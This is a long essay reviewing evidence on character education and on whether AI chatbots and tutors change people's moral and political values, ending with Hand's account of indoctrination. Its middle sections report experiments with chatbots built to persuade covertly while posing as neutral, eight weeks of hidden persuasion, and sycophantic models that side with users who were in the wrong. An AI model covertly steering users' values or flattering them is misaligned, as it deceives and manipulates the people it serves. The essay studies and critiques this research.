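Later sceptics, including some philosophers, have used the figure of 0.20 to argue that broad moral traits don't exist. *Moral Character* considers this an exaggeration, and it may be one, because a single test of honesty is a poor measure of a child, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of her algebra. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between total scores on two sets of k similar tests as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single tests. With r = 0.20 and ten tests in each set, this is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. So a child's record over ten temptations could predict her record over ten others fairly well, even though her response to one temptation predicts her response to another only weakly.

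Newer studies also find more consistency. *Moral Character* describes one in which college students reported their honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Students' averages from one half of the period correlated with their averages from the other half at 0.66 to 0.97. Self-reports may make people look steadier than they are, since someone who thinks of herself as honest will tend to say so every day. But another study, in which coders classified snippets of people's speech for things like empathy and blame, found correlations above 0.47.

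*Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about dishonesty itself. The researchers gave 1,916 people opportunities to cheat on three occasions, up to three years apart, and varied the task, the size of the reward and whether a lie earned money or got the person out of tedious work. In most cases people were strongly consistent. However, the situations all had the same basic structure, since a person could always gain by lying without giving herself away. Hartshorne and May, by contrast, compared more varied situations, such as marking a test, playing a party game and finding a coin. People may well be consistent across similar temptations and much less so across different ones.

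None of this shows that a school can make a child honest. People can differ in stable ways for reasons that teachers can't influence, and a disposition that lasts three years and carries over to a different task may be hard to change. Hartshorne and May thought that any consistency in their pupils had developed before the fifth grade and hardly grew over the next few years. If so, the twelve-year-old with the essay is already a little past the age when it mostly develops. To find out whether teaching changes anything, researchers have to compare pupils who get a programme with pupils who don't.

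### The average programme and the federal trial

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled 214 such comparisons from before 2018, with 307,512 participants. The average effect size was g = 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.28).

If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations means that the average pupil in a programme scores higher than about 59% of pupils without one. In a class of thirty, that would move an average pupil from about fifteenth place to about twelfth. A randomly chosen pupil from the programme would score higher than a randomly chosen pupil without it about 57% of the time. A school might find that worthwhile if the programme is cheap, but few parents would notice the difference in their own child.

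The true effect is probably smaller. Studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published, and Brown and colleagues found signs of this bias. Their estimate fell when they corrected for it, though it remained positive and statistically significant.

Mentoring and programmes that lasted a single session had larger effects than average. It seems unlikely that one lesson does more for character than a year of them, and there were few single-session studies. Their results may also look good because researchers tend to test pupils soon after a short lesson. Moral Dilemma Discussion, which comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, was one of three named programmes that repeatedly beat the average. Pupils argue about a hard case, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and have to defend their reasons. This is probably the closest thing in the meta-analysis to what a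 Socratic tutor would do.

The average is hard to interpret mainly because it covers so many different programmes. In *Character Education Research*, an unpublished conference paper from the University of Birmingham, Oldham and McLoughlin (2025) object that Brown and colleagues counted "any program intended to foster positive student development", including drug prevention. A drug prevention course can succeed without making anyone more honest or more curious. The combined figure of 0.24 is therefore weak evidence that a particular programme will teach a particular virtue.

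A large US government trial had much less encouraging results. The Social and Character Development Research Consortium's *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010) reports on seven elementary school programmes, tested over three years in 84 schools with more than 6,000 pupils. Pupils in the programme schools were no different from those in the comparison schools in their social and emotional competence, behaviour, marks or view of the school's climate. Schools ignoring the materials can't be the only reason, because teachers in the programme schools reported more activities meant to build character.

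One explanation is that the comparison schools also reported a variety of character activities as standard practice, though fewer of them. The trial therefore tested whether a packaged programme adds anything to what an ordinary school already does, whereas many of the studies behind the 0.24 may have used comparison groups that did less character education. An AI tutor that teaches honesty would likewise be adding to what pupils already get from parents, teachers and school assemblies.

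I would trust the federal result more than the average to predict how well a programme will work when a school buys it ready-made.

 The trial doesn't rule out that some programme works well in some schools, since it found only that these seven made no difference overall.

### What counts as a measure of character

Part of the disagreement may come from how studies measure results. Out of 981 articles on character education, Oldham and McLoughlin found 103 studies that tried a programme and took measurements afterwards. Only 60 of these had a comparison group, and only 18 of those 60 assigned pupils at random. Only seven studies compared a programme with some other activity, which helps rule out the possibility that pupils improved because adults were paying attention to them.

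The questionnaires were also weak. Oldham and McLoughlin's summary says 72% of quantitative studies lacked a valid measure, but their counts, 163 out of 215, make it 76%. They called a study's measures valid if at least half had been through factor analysis, a statistical check on whether answers to questions meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together.

Consistent answers are weak evidence that a questionnaire measures virtue. Suppose it asks pupils whether they tell the truth when lying would benefit them, return things they find, and own up to mistakes. Pupils who want to look good will agree with all three, so the answers will rise and fall together whether or not anyone is honest. A course on honesty makes this worse because it teaches pupils which answers look good. The course could also lower scores if pupils who have thought hard about honesty start to judge themselves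 more strictly.

Watching what pupils do avoids this problem, but it is expensive, covers only a few situations and often requires tricking them. Hartshorne and May told their examiners to guard against deceiving the children, which was probably difficult when handing out boxes with coins in them. They also abandoned a test that seated pupils so that anyone who copied a neighbour would copy wrong answers, because they still couldn't be sure who had copied.

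A single test of conduct also provides little evidence about a particular child, as the correlation of 0.20 implies, but it can provide a good deal about a programme. Oldham and McLoughlin cite the philosophers Randall Curren and Ben Kotzee, who argue that character is easier to measure in groups than in individuals. If a thousand pupils with a tutor and a thousand without one all get the same chance to change their answers, the effects of mood and situation largely cancel out, so a difference between the groups is meaningful. It would be unfair to use the same test to grade each pupil's honesty.

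### Selling facts to children

Curiosity is easier to test than honesty, because researchers can offer children something to be curious about. Alan and Mumcu (2024) did this in Turkey for *Nurturing Childhood Curiosity to Enhance Learning*, one of the strongest studies of any programme that aims at a trait. They ran two trials in 134 primary schools in poor neighbourhoods, with about 11,000 pupils, most of them in the fourth grade. They randomly assigned 68 schools to the programme and 66 to carry on as usual (details from the earlier working paper, Alan and Mumcu, 2023).

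The programme trained teachers to use mystery, surprise and humour to get a class wondering about a topic before they explained it. One teacher brought in a mysterious box containing information about the layers of the earth. Another used her hair to hide a fact about the phases of matter. The teachers were to teach this way for the rest of the school year, mainly in science.

At the end of the year, the researchers offered the children eight booklets on subjects such as space, animals and vehicles, each containing ten little-known facts (for example, the "black box" in an aeroplane is orange). Each child had ten tokens, which she could exchange for small gifts, and said how many she would give up for the booklet she most wanted. The researchers then drew a price at random. Children who had offered at least that much got the booklet at the drawn price, and the rest kept their tokens. A child's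 offer did not affect the price, so bluffing could only make her overpay or miss a booklet she would happily have bought.

Pupils of the trained teachers offered about 0.35 tokens more than other pupils, who offered 6.14 on average. This effect of 0.11 standard deviations would move an average pupil to about the 54th percentile. A week later the researchers returned unannounced with a 40-question test on the booklets, and the pupils of trained teachers scored 0.11 standard deviations higher. Their science scores were 0.08 standard deviations higher, but their mathematics and Turkish scores didn't change significantly.

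One weakness of the token game is that in many classes the researchers ignored the children's offers and gave booklets to a random half of them. They did this so that treated and untreated classes would have the same number of booklets, which they needed to compare what pupils remembered. In the second trial they did it in 95% of classes and told the children how likely it was, so most of those children were making offers they would probably never have to honour. An offer also depends on how much a child wants the gifts, though random assignment should have balanced that between the groups.

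About three years later, after long school closures during the pandemic, the researchers located 86% of the pupils from the first trial. The follow-up sample included only those registered at a state middle school in the province, who made up 72% of the original pupils. Those whose teachers had had the training still did better on the booklet test, by 0.14, and in science, by 0.07. A little surprisingly, the gap on the booklet test was no smaller than it had been after a week, perhaps because the more curious children had gone on picking up facts of this kind. The researchers didn't repeat the token game, so they showed that the knowledge lasted but not whether the children were still willing to pay for facts.

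### A new politics textbook

Attitudes can shift further than this when a government controls the curriculum. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high-school politics textbooks whose stated aim was to give students "a correct worldview". The reform gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether a government can shape students' views this way.

Provinces adopted the new books in different years, and only for new students. Suppose one province switched for students who entered high school in 2008, and another waited until 2009. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, could compare the 2008 entrants with the 2007 entrants in the first province, then subtract the difference between the same two groups in the second province, where both had the old books. This removes lasting differences between provinces and changes that affected the whole country.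 The timing wasn't random, since each province waited until its teachers were ready, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have changed so sharply from one year's students to the next.

Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had left school about three years earlier. As the government wanted, those who had studied the new textbooks trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic, and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and of free markets.

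The new books did not achieve all their aims. They had no significant effect on students' sense of national identity, and support for protecting the environment moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. This last result suggests that students were not only reciting approved answers, since they would presumably have done so on the environment too.

Students' behavior changed less than their beliefs. Those with the new textbooks were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, which is consistent with their doubts about markets. They were not significantly more active in politics, and worked with members of ethnic minorities about as often as before. Cantoni and colleagues point out that students in Beijing had few opportunities for political activity, so the survey may have missed later changes in behavior. The sample also came from China's most selective universities, whose students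 had learned their textbooks unusually well, so other students may have absorbed less.

### What a tutor could supply

The teaching in both of the strong studies had effects that lasted for years, but these were clearer for knowledge and attitudes than for conduct. Neither study tested a moral virtue such as honesty. An AI tutor could supply some of what made these programmes work but would struggle with the rest.

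An AI tutor could easily create suspense before a lesson by opening with a puzzle about Mars, as a teacher would, and it can choose the puzzle to suit the child. It would also do so every time, whereas the Turkish teachers estimated that they had carried out 81% of the programme. A company can change how its tutor opens a lesson for every pupil overnight. The researchers dropped middle schools from the study because teachers there said that large classes and a crowded curriculum left no room for the method. Large classes wouldn't be a problem for a tutor that teaches one pupil at a time.

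A tutor can also partly recreate a dilemma discussion by posing the case of the stolen drug, asking for reasons and bringing up the other side. But the effect of these discussions may depend on having to defend a view in front of classmates who really disagree, and a tutor can't supply those classmates.

Other children mattered in the Turkish schools too. In the programme schools, pupils who got no booklet but had a friend who received the one they wanted scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the surprise test than pupils in the same position in other schools, apparently because the friends talked about what they had read. This difference was larger than the programme's effect on pupils as a whole. Hartshorne and May likewise found that cheating was more closely related to a group's standards than to an individual's ideas. A pupil working alone with a tutor has no group to influence her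 in this way, unless her teacher brings what she has learned back into the classroom.

Mentoring is harder to judge because the average in Brown and colleagues doesn't separate two reasons it might work. One is that someone gives a child regular attention and good advice, and an AI tutor could offer a fair amount of that. The other is that the child doesn't want to disappoint a person she respects, in which case an AI tutor probably can't replace the mentor.

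The Chinese textbooks had advantages that few AI tutors share. Students had to study them for three years, and the college entrance exam tested their content. A school tutor that pupils use for a few minutes a week is in a much weaker position, and a general chatbot that they use every day has no syllabus. A tutor that a ministry built into a compulsory course would be closer to the textbooks.

Teachers in the 1920s talked about honesty in class and hoped students would apply it to their homework, but Hartshorne and May gave good reasons to doubt that they did. An AI tutor can be present while students do their homework, week after week. If honesty is as specific to situations as Hartshorne and May believed, a student may become honest about essays and stay just as likely to keep a coin she finds in a puzzle box. Honesty about essays would still be worth something to her teacher, but a company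 that promised parents an honest child would need to test her outside schoolwork too, in situations like finding the coin.

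## How far AI systems change what people value

Researchers have run many experiments on whether chatbots can change adults' minds. Most concern politics and last a single session. A few test whether chatbots can change moral judgements, which is closer to what a tutor that taught character would do.

### Talking people round about right and wrong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight short scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated each scene, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to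 change the rating. For the other four, a control chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenes once more.

The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating of a scene was above 5, for instance by bringing up the pressures on the person who had done wrong. It argued for strictness if the rating was below 5, and picked a side at random if it was exactly 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" that should work mainly through questions and comparisons and never reveal which way it was pushing. It is a strong example of the leading questions that critics worry a Socratic tutor will ask pupils.

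On average, ratings moved the way the chatbot pushed them:

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages cover only the 26 people who supplied data in the stricter direction, because the others had rated none of their four scenes low enough. Among all 47 people, the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

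The chatbot had less influence on participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Its overall effect on these ratings was modest straight after the chat and had disappeared two weeks later.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the persuasion. They may be right, but the ratings are indirect evidence, because someone can find two chatbots equally convincing and still notice that one is arguing for something.

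### Drift towards the middle

The design could produce some of this pattern without any persuasion, through regression to the mean. A single rating is partly chance, so a participant who hurriedly gives the teacher with the ruler an 8 would probably give a slightly lower rating if asked again, and one who hurriedly gives a 2 would probably give a slightly higher one. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the midpoint, which is also where extreme ratings tend to move on their own.

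The steady control ratings in the table don't rule this out, because they combine scenes first rated high with scenes first rated low, so upward and downward drift would cancel out. In a supplement, Teng and colleagues separate the control scenes that people first rated above 5 from those they first rated below 5. Immediately after the chat, neither set of control ratings had changed significantly, whereas the ratings the chatbot had targeted had moved. The difference between targeted and control ratings was significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008), so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect.

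Regression to the mean may explain a good part of the effect two weeks later. By then, control scenes with high first ratings had also fallen significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression. They argue that the persuasion lasted because persuaded ratings stayed stable over the same fortnight. But if only the control ratings fell, the gap between the two narrowed. The supplement doesn't report the most useful comparison, which would be between the total change from first to last rating in persuaded scenes and in control scenes that started equally high. In the stricter direction, low control ratings also rose slightly, and the two conditions did not differ significantly in how they changed over the fortnight.

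The paper's effect sizes are also wrong, or at least mislabelled. It reports d = 0.181 for the overall difference between the two chatbots, from a paired test with t(50) = 3.514. In a paired test, d is normally t / √n, which for 51 people is 3.514 / √51, or about 0.49, so the reported value understates this difference.

The paper overstates some of its effect sizes. It reports d = 1.576 for the immediate shift towards strictness and 2.269 for the shift two weeks later. Judging by the published averages and p-values, these numbers are actually the standard deviations of people's changes. Dividing the average changes by them gives a d of about 0.79 straight after the chat and 0.65 two weeks later. For leniency, the same correction gives 0.54 and 0.51. This matters because the paper says that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages did move slightly further, but the paper reports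 no significant difference between the immediate and two-week ratings.

Another problem is that the control chatbot never discussed the scenes. Someone who spends five minutes thinking about why the manager promoted his relative may judge him less harshly even if nobody tries to persuade them. A chatbot that discussed the scene without trying to change people's judgments would have shown how much of the change came from persuasion.

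I still accept that the chatbot changed people's judgements in the short term. It is less clear that it changed their "moral values", the term used in the paper's title. The researchers chose scenes that people in a pilot study had rated near the midpoint, with middling confidence, because such ratings have room to change. A participant who becomes more lenient towards the manager may value fairness as much as before and just have thought of an excuse.

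### Shifting a principle

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to shift how people judge moral dilemmas in general, rather than their view of one manager. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a person, and the other from whatever produces the best overall outcome. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 124 adults judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

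The researchers used a method called process dissociation to separate the two kinds of moral thinking. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would produce a large benefit, so rules count against the harm but outcomes count in its favour. In the other ten, the harm would achieve little, so both count against it. A person's leaning towards outcomes is U = C − I, where C is the share of low-benefit harms she rejects and I is the share of high-benefit harms she rejects. Her leaning towards rules is D = I / (1 − U). Someone who rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and four of the ten high-benefit ones has U = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

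Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it was built to express and left the other about the same. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't explain these differences, because it should have moved both groups in the same way.

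This is better evidence than the Hong Kong study that a chatbot's influence can last for weeks. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they had decided with the chatbot's help without adopting its principle.

The second experiment tested for effects beyond the dilemmas. After the discussions, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and restrictions on guns. The rule-based chatbot had strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and people with a stronger leaning were less willing to vote for each policy. The outcome-based chatbot had no such indirect effect. These results come from a mediation analysis, which traces an effect through an intermediate step. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but not the leanings, so the evidence that the leanings affected policy support is weaker than the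 evidence that the chatbots affected the leanings.

An AI tutor also favours one kind of reason whenever it explains a rule. It can tell the girl with the essay due tomorrow that deceiving her teacher is wrong, or that she will learn less if she copies. If a year of such explanations influenced her the way 20 discussions influenced these adults, she might come to think about other moral questions in the same terms. Neither experiment tests this, but both make it more plausible.

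### What makes a conversation persuasive

Much larger experiments on political opinions give a better idea of why chatbots persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Conversations changed opinions more than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of their immediate effect remained.

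Part of conversation's advantage may be its length. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which leaves room for far more evidence than 200 words can hold. Of the strategies the researchers tried, telling the models to supply facts and evidence made them most persuasive. Telling them to recast the issue in terms of the person's own moral outlook worked less well than just telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

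Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal details about the user added less than one percentage point for every method they tested. This is some evidence against the fear that a tutor with a memory could influence a child far more by tailoring each nudge to her. But the researchers gave the models only a few facts about each person, and a tutor may have a year of conversations to draw on.

Chatbots can also appeal to values people already hold. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans each discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for cuts and one for increases, both largely by appealing to careful use of public money, and the third stayed neutral. On an eight-point scale, average support for spending fell by 0.44 points among people who talked to the chatbot that argued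 for cuts and rose by 0.18 among those who talked to the one that argued for increases.

It also fell by 0.25 after the neutral chatbot. Only the chatbot that argued for increases had a significantly different effect from the neutral one, so part of the drop in the group that heard the case for cuts may have come from discussing the budget at all. Another 178 people dropped out of the study or did too little to be counted, and those who disliked the chatbots' arguments may have been more likely to leave.

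Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which a chatbot whose framing clashes with people's values pushes them the other way, but their figures hardly support it. Twelve of the 35 conservatives who heard the case for cuts ended up wanting more spending, but so did nine of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. Wise and colleagues say that over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that argued for increases, but most of those liberals just kept the same answer. Only 11% moved in the opposite direction, compared with 13% of liberals who had the neutral chatbot.

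The conversations had no significant effect on preferences about schools, crime prevention or anything else the researchers asked about. If they had made people thriftier in general, they would probably have changed their preferences about other budgets too. The chatbot seems instead to have used a value to change a choice without changing the value itself.

Writing with a biased AI assistant may change people's attitudes without any argument. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) had people write about public questions with an assistant that suggested how to continue, always favouring one side. The two experiments had 2,582 participants and covered topics including the death penalty and standardised tests, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey afterwards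 found that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's side.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than reading ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias didn't prevent this. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept a suggestion have in effect written the opinion themselves, and people tend to come to agree with what they write.

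The earlier experiment on essays about money and happiness did not establish whether chatbots change people's opinions as well as their writing. The experiments on autocomplete suggest that AI writing help sometimes does both. A tutor that finishes a pupil's sentences might therefore influence her opinions more than one that argues with her, even if its makers never meant it to teach values.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

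In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and the other usual features, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about basic income.

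The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or to about the 64th percentile. That is more than the average effect of 0.24 for school character programmes, but the researchers measured the conversation's effect minutes after it ended.

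The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to encourage the subject. Four in ten people in the group never encountered it. The researchers estimate that even people who did receive an argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. That is far less than after the open conversation, which was entirely about basic income rather than a chat about something else that mentioned it in passing.

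People in the hidden group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

A tutor would have many more openings to talk about honesty than this chatbot had to talk about basic income. Honesty comes up whenever a pupil cites a source, guesses an answer or asks for a finished essay. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect of persuasion builds up with repetition. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, and the persuasion worked no better on them. But these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion about a remark that a child hears two hundred times.

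The study is more encouraging for people who want tutors to teach character openly, because the chatbot that did not hide its aim was by far the more persuasive. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it, attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about three-fifths of that shift remained three weeks later. A tutor that occasionally held a proper discussion of honesty might influence learners more than one that slipped a remark into every lesson.

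### A chatbot that takes your side

AI products can change people's values even when the companies that make them don't intend it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery, which chatbots can learn when companies train them to please users. The researchers gave 11 models questions from people who wanted advice or described something they had done. The models approved of the person's actions 49% more often than humans did. In one test, the models took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may have changed.

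Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of flattery. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. On a seven-point scale, the approval group rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than the disapproval group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of the disapproval group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the approval group.

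None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So it is unclear how much flattery made people more stubborn and how much criticism made them more contrite. Either way, the chatbot's attitude affected whether people took responsibility for what they had done, and responsibility is one of the traits character educators most want to teach.

Flattering replies had about the same effect whether their tone was warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike, and whether or not people were told that the advice came from an AI. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it, so a company that judges its chatbot by return visits would see flattery as a success.

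Many pupils use one general chatbot for both homework and company, so a boy who has fallen out with a classmate over a group project may well ask it who was right. A tutor that only teaches mathematics will hear about few such quarrels. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. This suggests that having the chatbot ask about the classmate could be a fairly simple remedy.

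### What children make of a machine's word

All these participants were adults. Research on children has mostly asked whether they trust machines, which affects how much a machine could influence them.

Young children trust AI systems a good deal. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, four- to six-year-olds preferred asking a voice assistant about science to asking another child, and they rated the assistant as better at answering. The quality of the explanations made little difference, even when they were circular. The children's preference was sensible in a way, since a voice assistant can usually answer more science questions than a child their age.

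Earlier experiments found that children also give way to robots under pressure. In a typical conformity experiment, a robot gives a wrong answer and researchers watch whether the person goes along with it. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of how students respond when a robot gets a mathematics problem wrong, reports that children under ten tended to conform in this earlier work, while adults in many of the studies resisted. However, a child may go along with a robot's answer without believing it.

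Robots have influenced curiosity too. The reading experiment with an enthusiastic robot, from the review by Desvaux and colleagues, is perhaps the nearest thing to evidence that a machine can pass on a trait by example. But the robot was physically present and the experiment looked at behaviour soon afterwards, and a child can pick up enthusiasm for an afternoon without becoming more curious in the long term.

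Children's trust in machines changes as they grow up. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which older children were less inclined than younger ones to treat a machine as a person, but more inclined to trust its information. Other research in the review found that schoolchildren were more sceptical than adults of robots that made mistakes.

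In one study, 115 learners aged 8 to 18 designed chatbots and explained what made them trustworthy. Those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than the older teenagers did, though this comparison is rough because there were only 24 learners in the younger group and 15 in the older one. Some of the younger learners built chatbots to give wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. By that reasoning, a tutor would be trustworthy if it carried out its maker's plan, whatever the plan was.

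Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 Chinese middle-school students and interviewed some of them for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*. The students had fairly high trust in chatbots and tended to overestimate how well they understood AI. But they used chatbots mainly to look things up and polish their writing, and the researchers did not find the strong emotional trust that some news reports describe.

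People who trust a chatbot's facts may not trust its moral opinions. In *The Minds That Matter*, children judged a robot to be intelligent and good to learn from if it seemed able to think, and kind if it seemed able to feel. A child who makes this distinction might trust an AI tutor's explanation of fractions but ignore its advice about friendship. A warm manner could weaken the distinction by making a tutor that is good at fractions seem kind too.

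### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of how an AI tutor affects children's values, at least among the preprints of 2025 and 2026. The existing trials measure learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a mathematics tutor with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked all the AI tutor's messages and approved 76% of them with almost no changes, and the pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) also reports short-term gains in attainment, from trials in which a tutor improved pupils' extended written answers in GCSE science, the exam course that English pupils take at about 16.

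Without such a trial, people have to guess from the experiments on adults, and it isn't obvious whether the effect on children would be larger or smaller. Children may be easier to influence because they have fewer settled views, and the Chinese textbooks did change what teenagers believed. But a child hears about honesty from parents, teachers and friends every day, so a tutor's opinion might have little effect, whereas most of the adults had probably given little thought to basic income. Children also leave tutors they dislike, as the pupils in Tennessee did, while the adults in these experiments had agreed to take part and were usually paid.

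The experiments are also too short. A single-session experiment can overstate a tutor's influence, because part of the effect fades within weeks. It can also understate that influence, because a tutor can repeat itself for years and a child may build later opinions on earlier ones. The longest experiment, the eight-week study, involved too few persuasive conversations to show the effect of steady repetition.

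Even a lasting change in what people say may not affect what they do. Participants in Hong Kong became more lenient about a wrong without reliably changing the punishment they thought it deserved. The letters in the flattery experiment are the closest evidence to actual behavior, but nobody checked whether the writers sent them. Hartshorne and May found a century ago that children's knowledge of right and wrong poorly predicted whether they would cheat, so a pupil who has learned to praise honesty to her tutor may still cheat.

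Researchers could measure conduct without much difficulty. Trials of AI tutors already put pupils in comparable groups and test them, so researchers could add Hartshorne and May's self-marking test. The trial would need to last at least a school year and include enough pupils to detect a small difference, probably far more than 165.

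## When shaping becomes indoctrination or unjustified paternalism

Even if a long trial showed that an AI tutor had made its pupils more honest, some parents would still ask how, because a tutor could teach a good trait by bad means. They might complain that it had indoctrinated their child by getting her to hold beliefs without regard to the reasons for them. They might also call it paternalistic if it had interfered with her choices, without her consent, for her own good.

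Indoctrination and paternalism can each occur without the other. A government that drills children in loyalty to keep itself in power indoctrinates them, but this isn't paternalism because it isn't done for their good. A tutor that switches itself off at 10 p.m. so that a pupil gets some sleep is paternalistic, even though it doesn't teach her to believe anything.

### Three claims that seem to conflict

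Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, tackled the problem of indoctrination in the book *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018). Hand (2019), in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, sums it up as three claims that are hard to hold together:

1. Moral education aims to get children to adopt moral standards and believe that these are justified.
2. Reasonable people disagree about what morality requires and why.
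3. Teaching a standard as justified when reasonable people disagree about it is indoctrination.

If all three are true, a teacher who succeeds at moral education has indoctrinated her pupils. The same goes for parents, so leaving values to families doesn't solve the problem. *A call to moral arms* (Hobbs, 2020), a review of the book, lists three responses that Hand rejects: denying that children need moral education, accepting a little indoctrination, and teaching children about morality without recommending any of it.

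Hand instead limits the second claim. People reasonably disagree about a good deal of morality, but not, he argues, about all of it.

### Rules that every group needs

Hand calls a standard moral if the person who holds it wants everyone to follow it and supports some penalty for breaking it. A girl who keeps her room tidy has a standard, but her standard against lying is a moral one if she expects other people not to lie either and thinks liars deserve at least a telling-off. Because morality involves holding other people to rules, Hand thinks it needs a justification that could persuade someone who doesn't yet accept it.

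In *Moral education and indoctrination*, Hand (2018) starts this justification from three lasting facts about human life. People are roughly equal, so nobody is strong enough to ignore the threat from everyone else. They care somewhat about strangers, but less than about themselves and their families. And there isn't enough of everything to go round. People therefore compete, with a fair chance of winning and limited concern for whoever loses, so any group is liable to fall into conflict or stop cooperating. Hand calls this the "problem of sociality", a term from the philosopher David Copp.

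Self-interest and sympathy reduce the problem but don't reliably solve it. A group also needs members who hold themselves and each other to certain rules. Bans on killing, harming and stealing protect people and their property. Bans on lying and cheating, along with duties to be fair, keep promises and help those in need, let people trust each other enough to cooperate. Hand considers these rules robustly justified.

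The next step is to match the teaching method to the strength of the case for each moral standard. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020), Hand says that teachers should teach justified standards, such as not cheating, directively, aiming to persuade pupils to accept them. They should teach controversial standards, such as not eating meat or always voting, nondirectively, setting out the arguments and leaving the conclusion open. Hand also says that teachers should persuade pupils to reject standards that people have decisive reason to reject. His examples of these include a ban on homosexual acts, so a tutor that followed this part of the theory would openly contradict some religious families.

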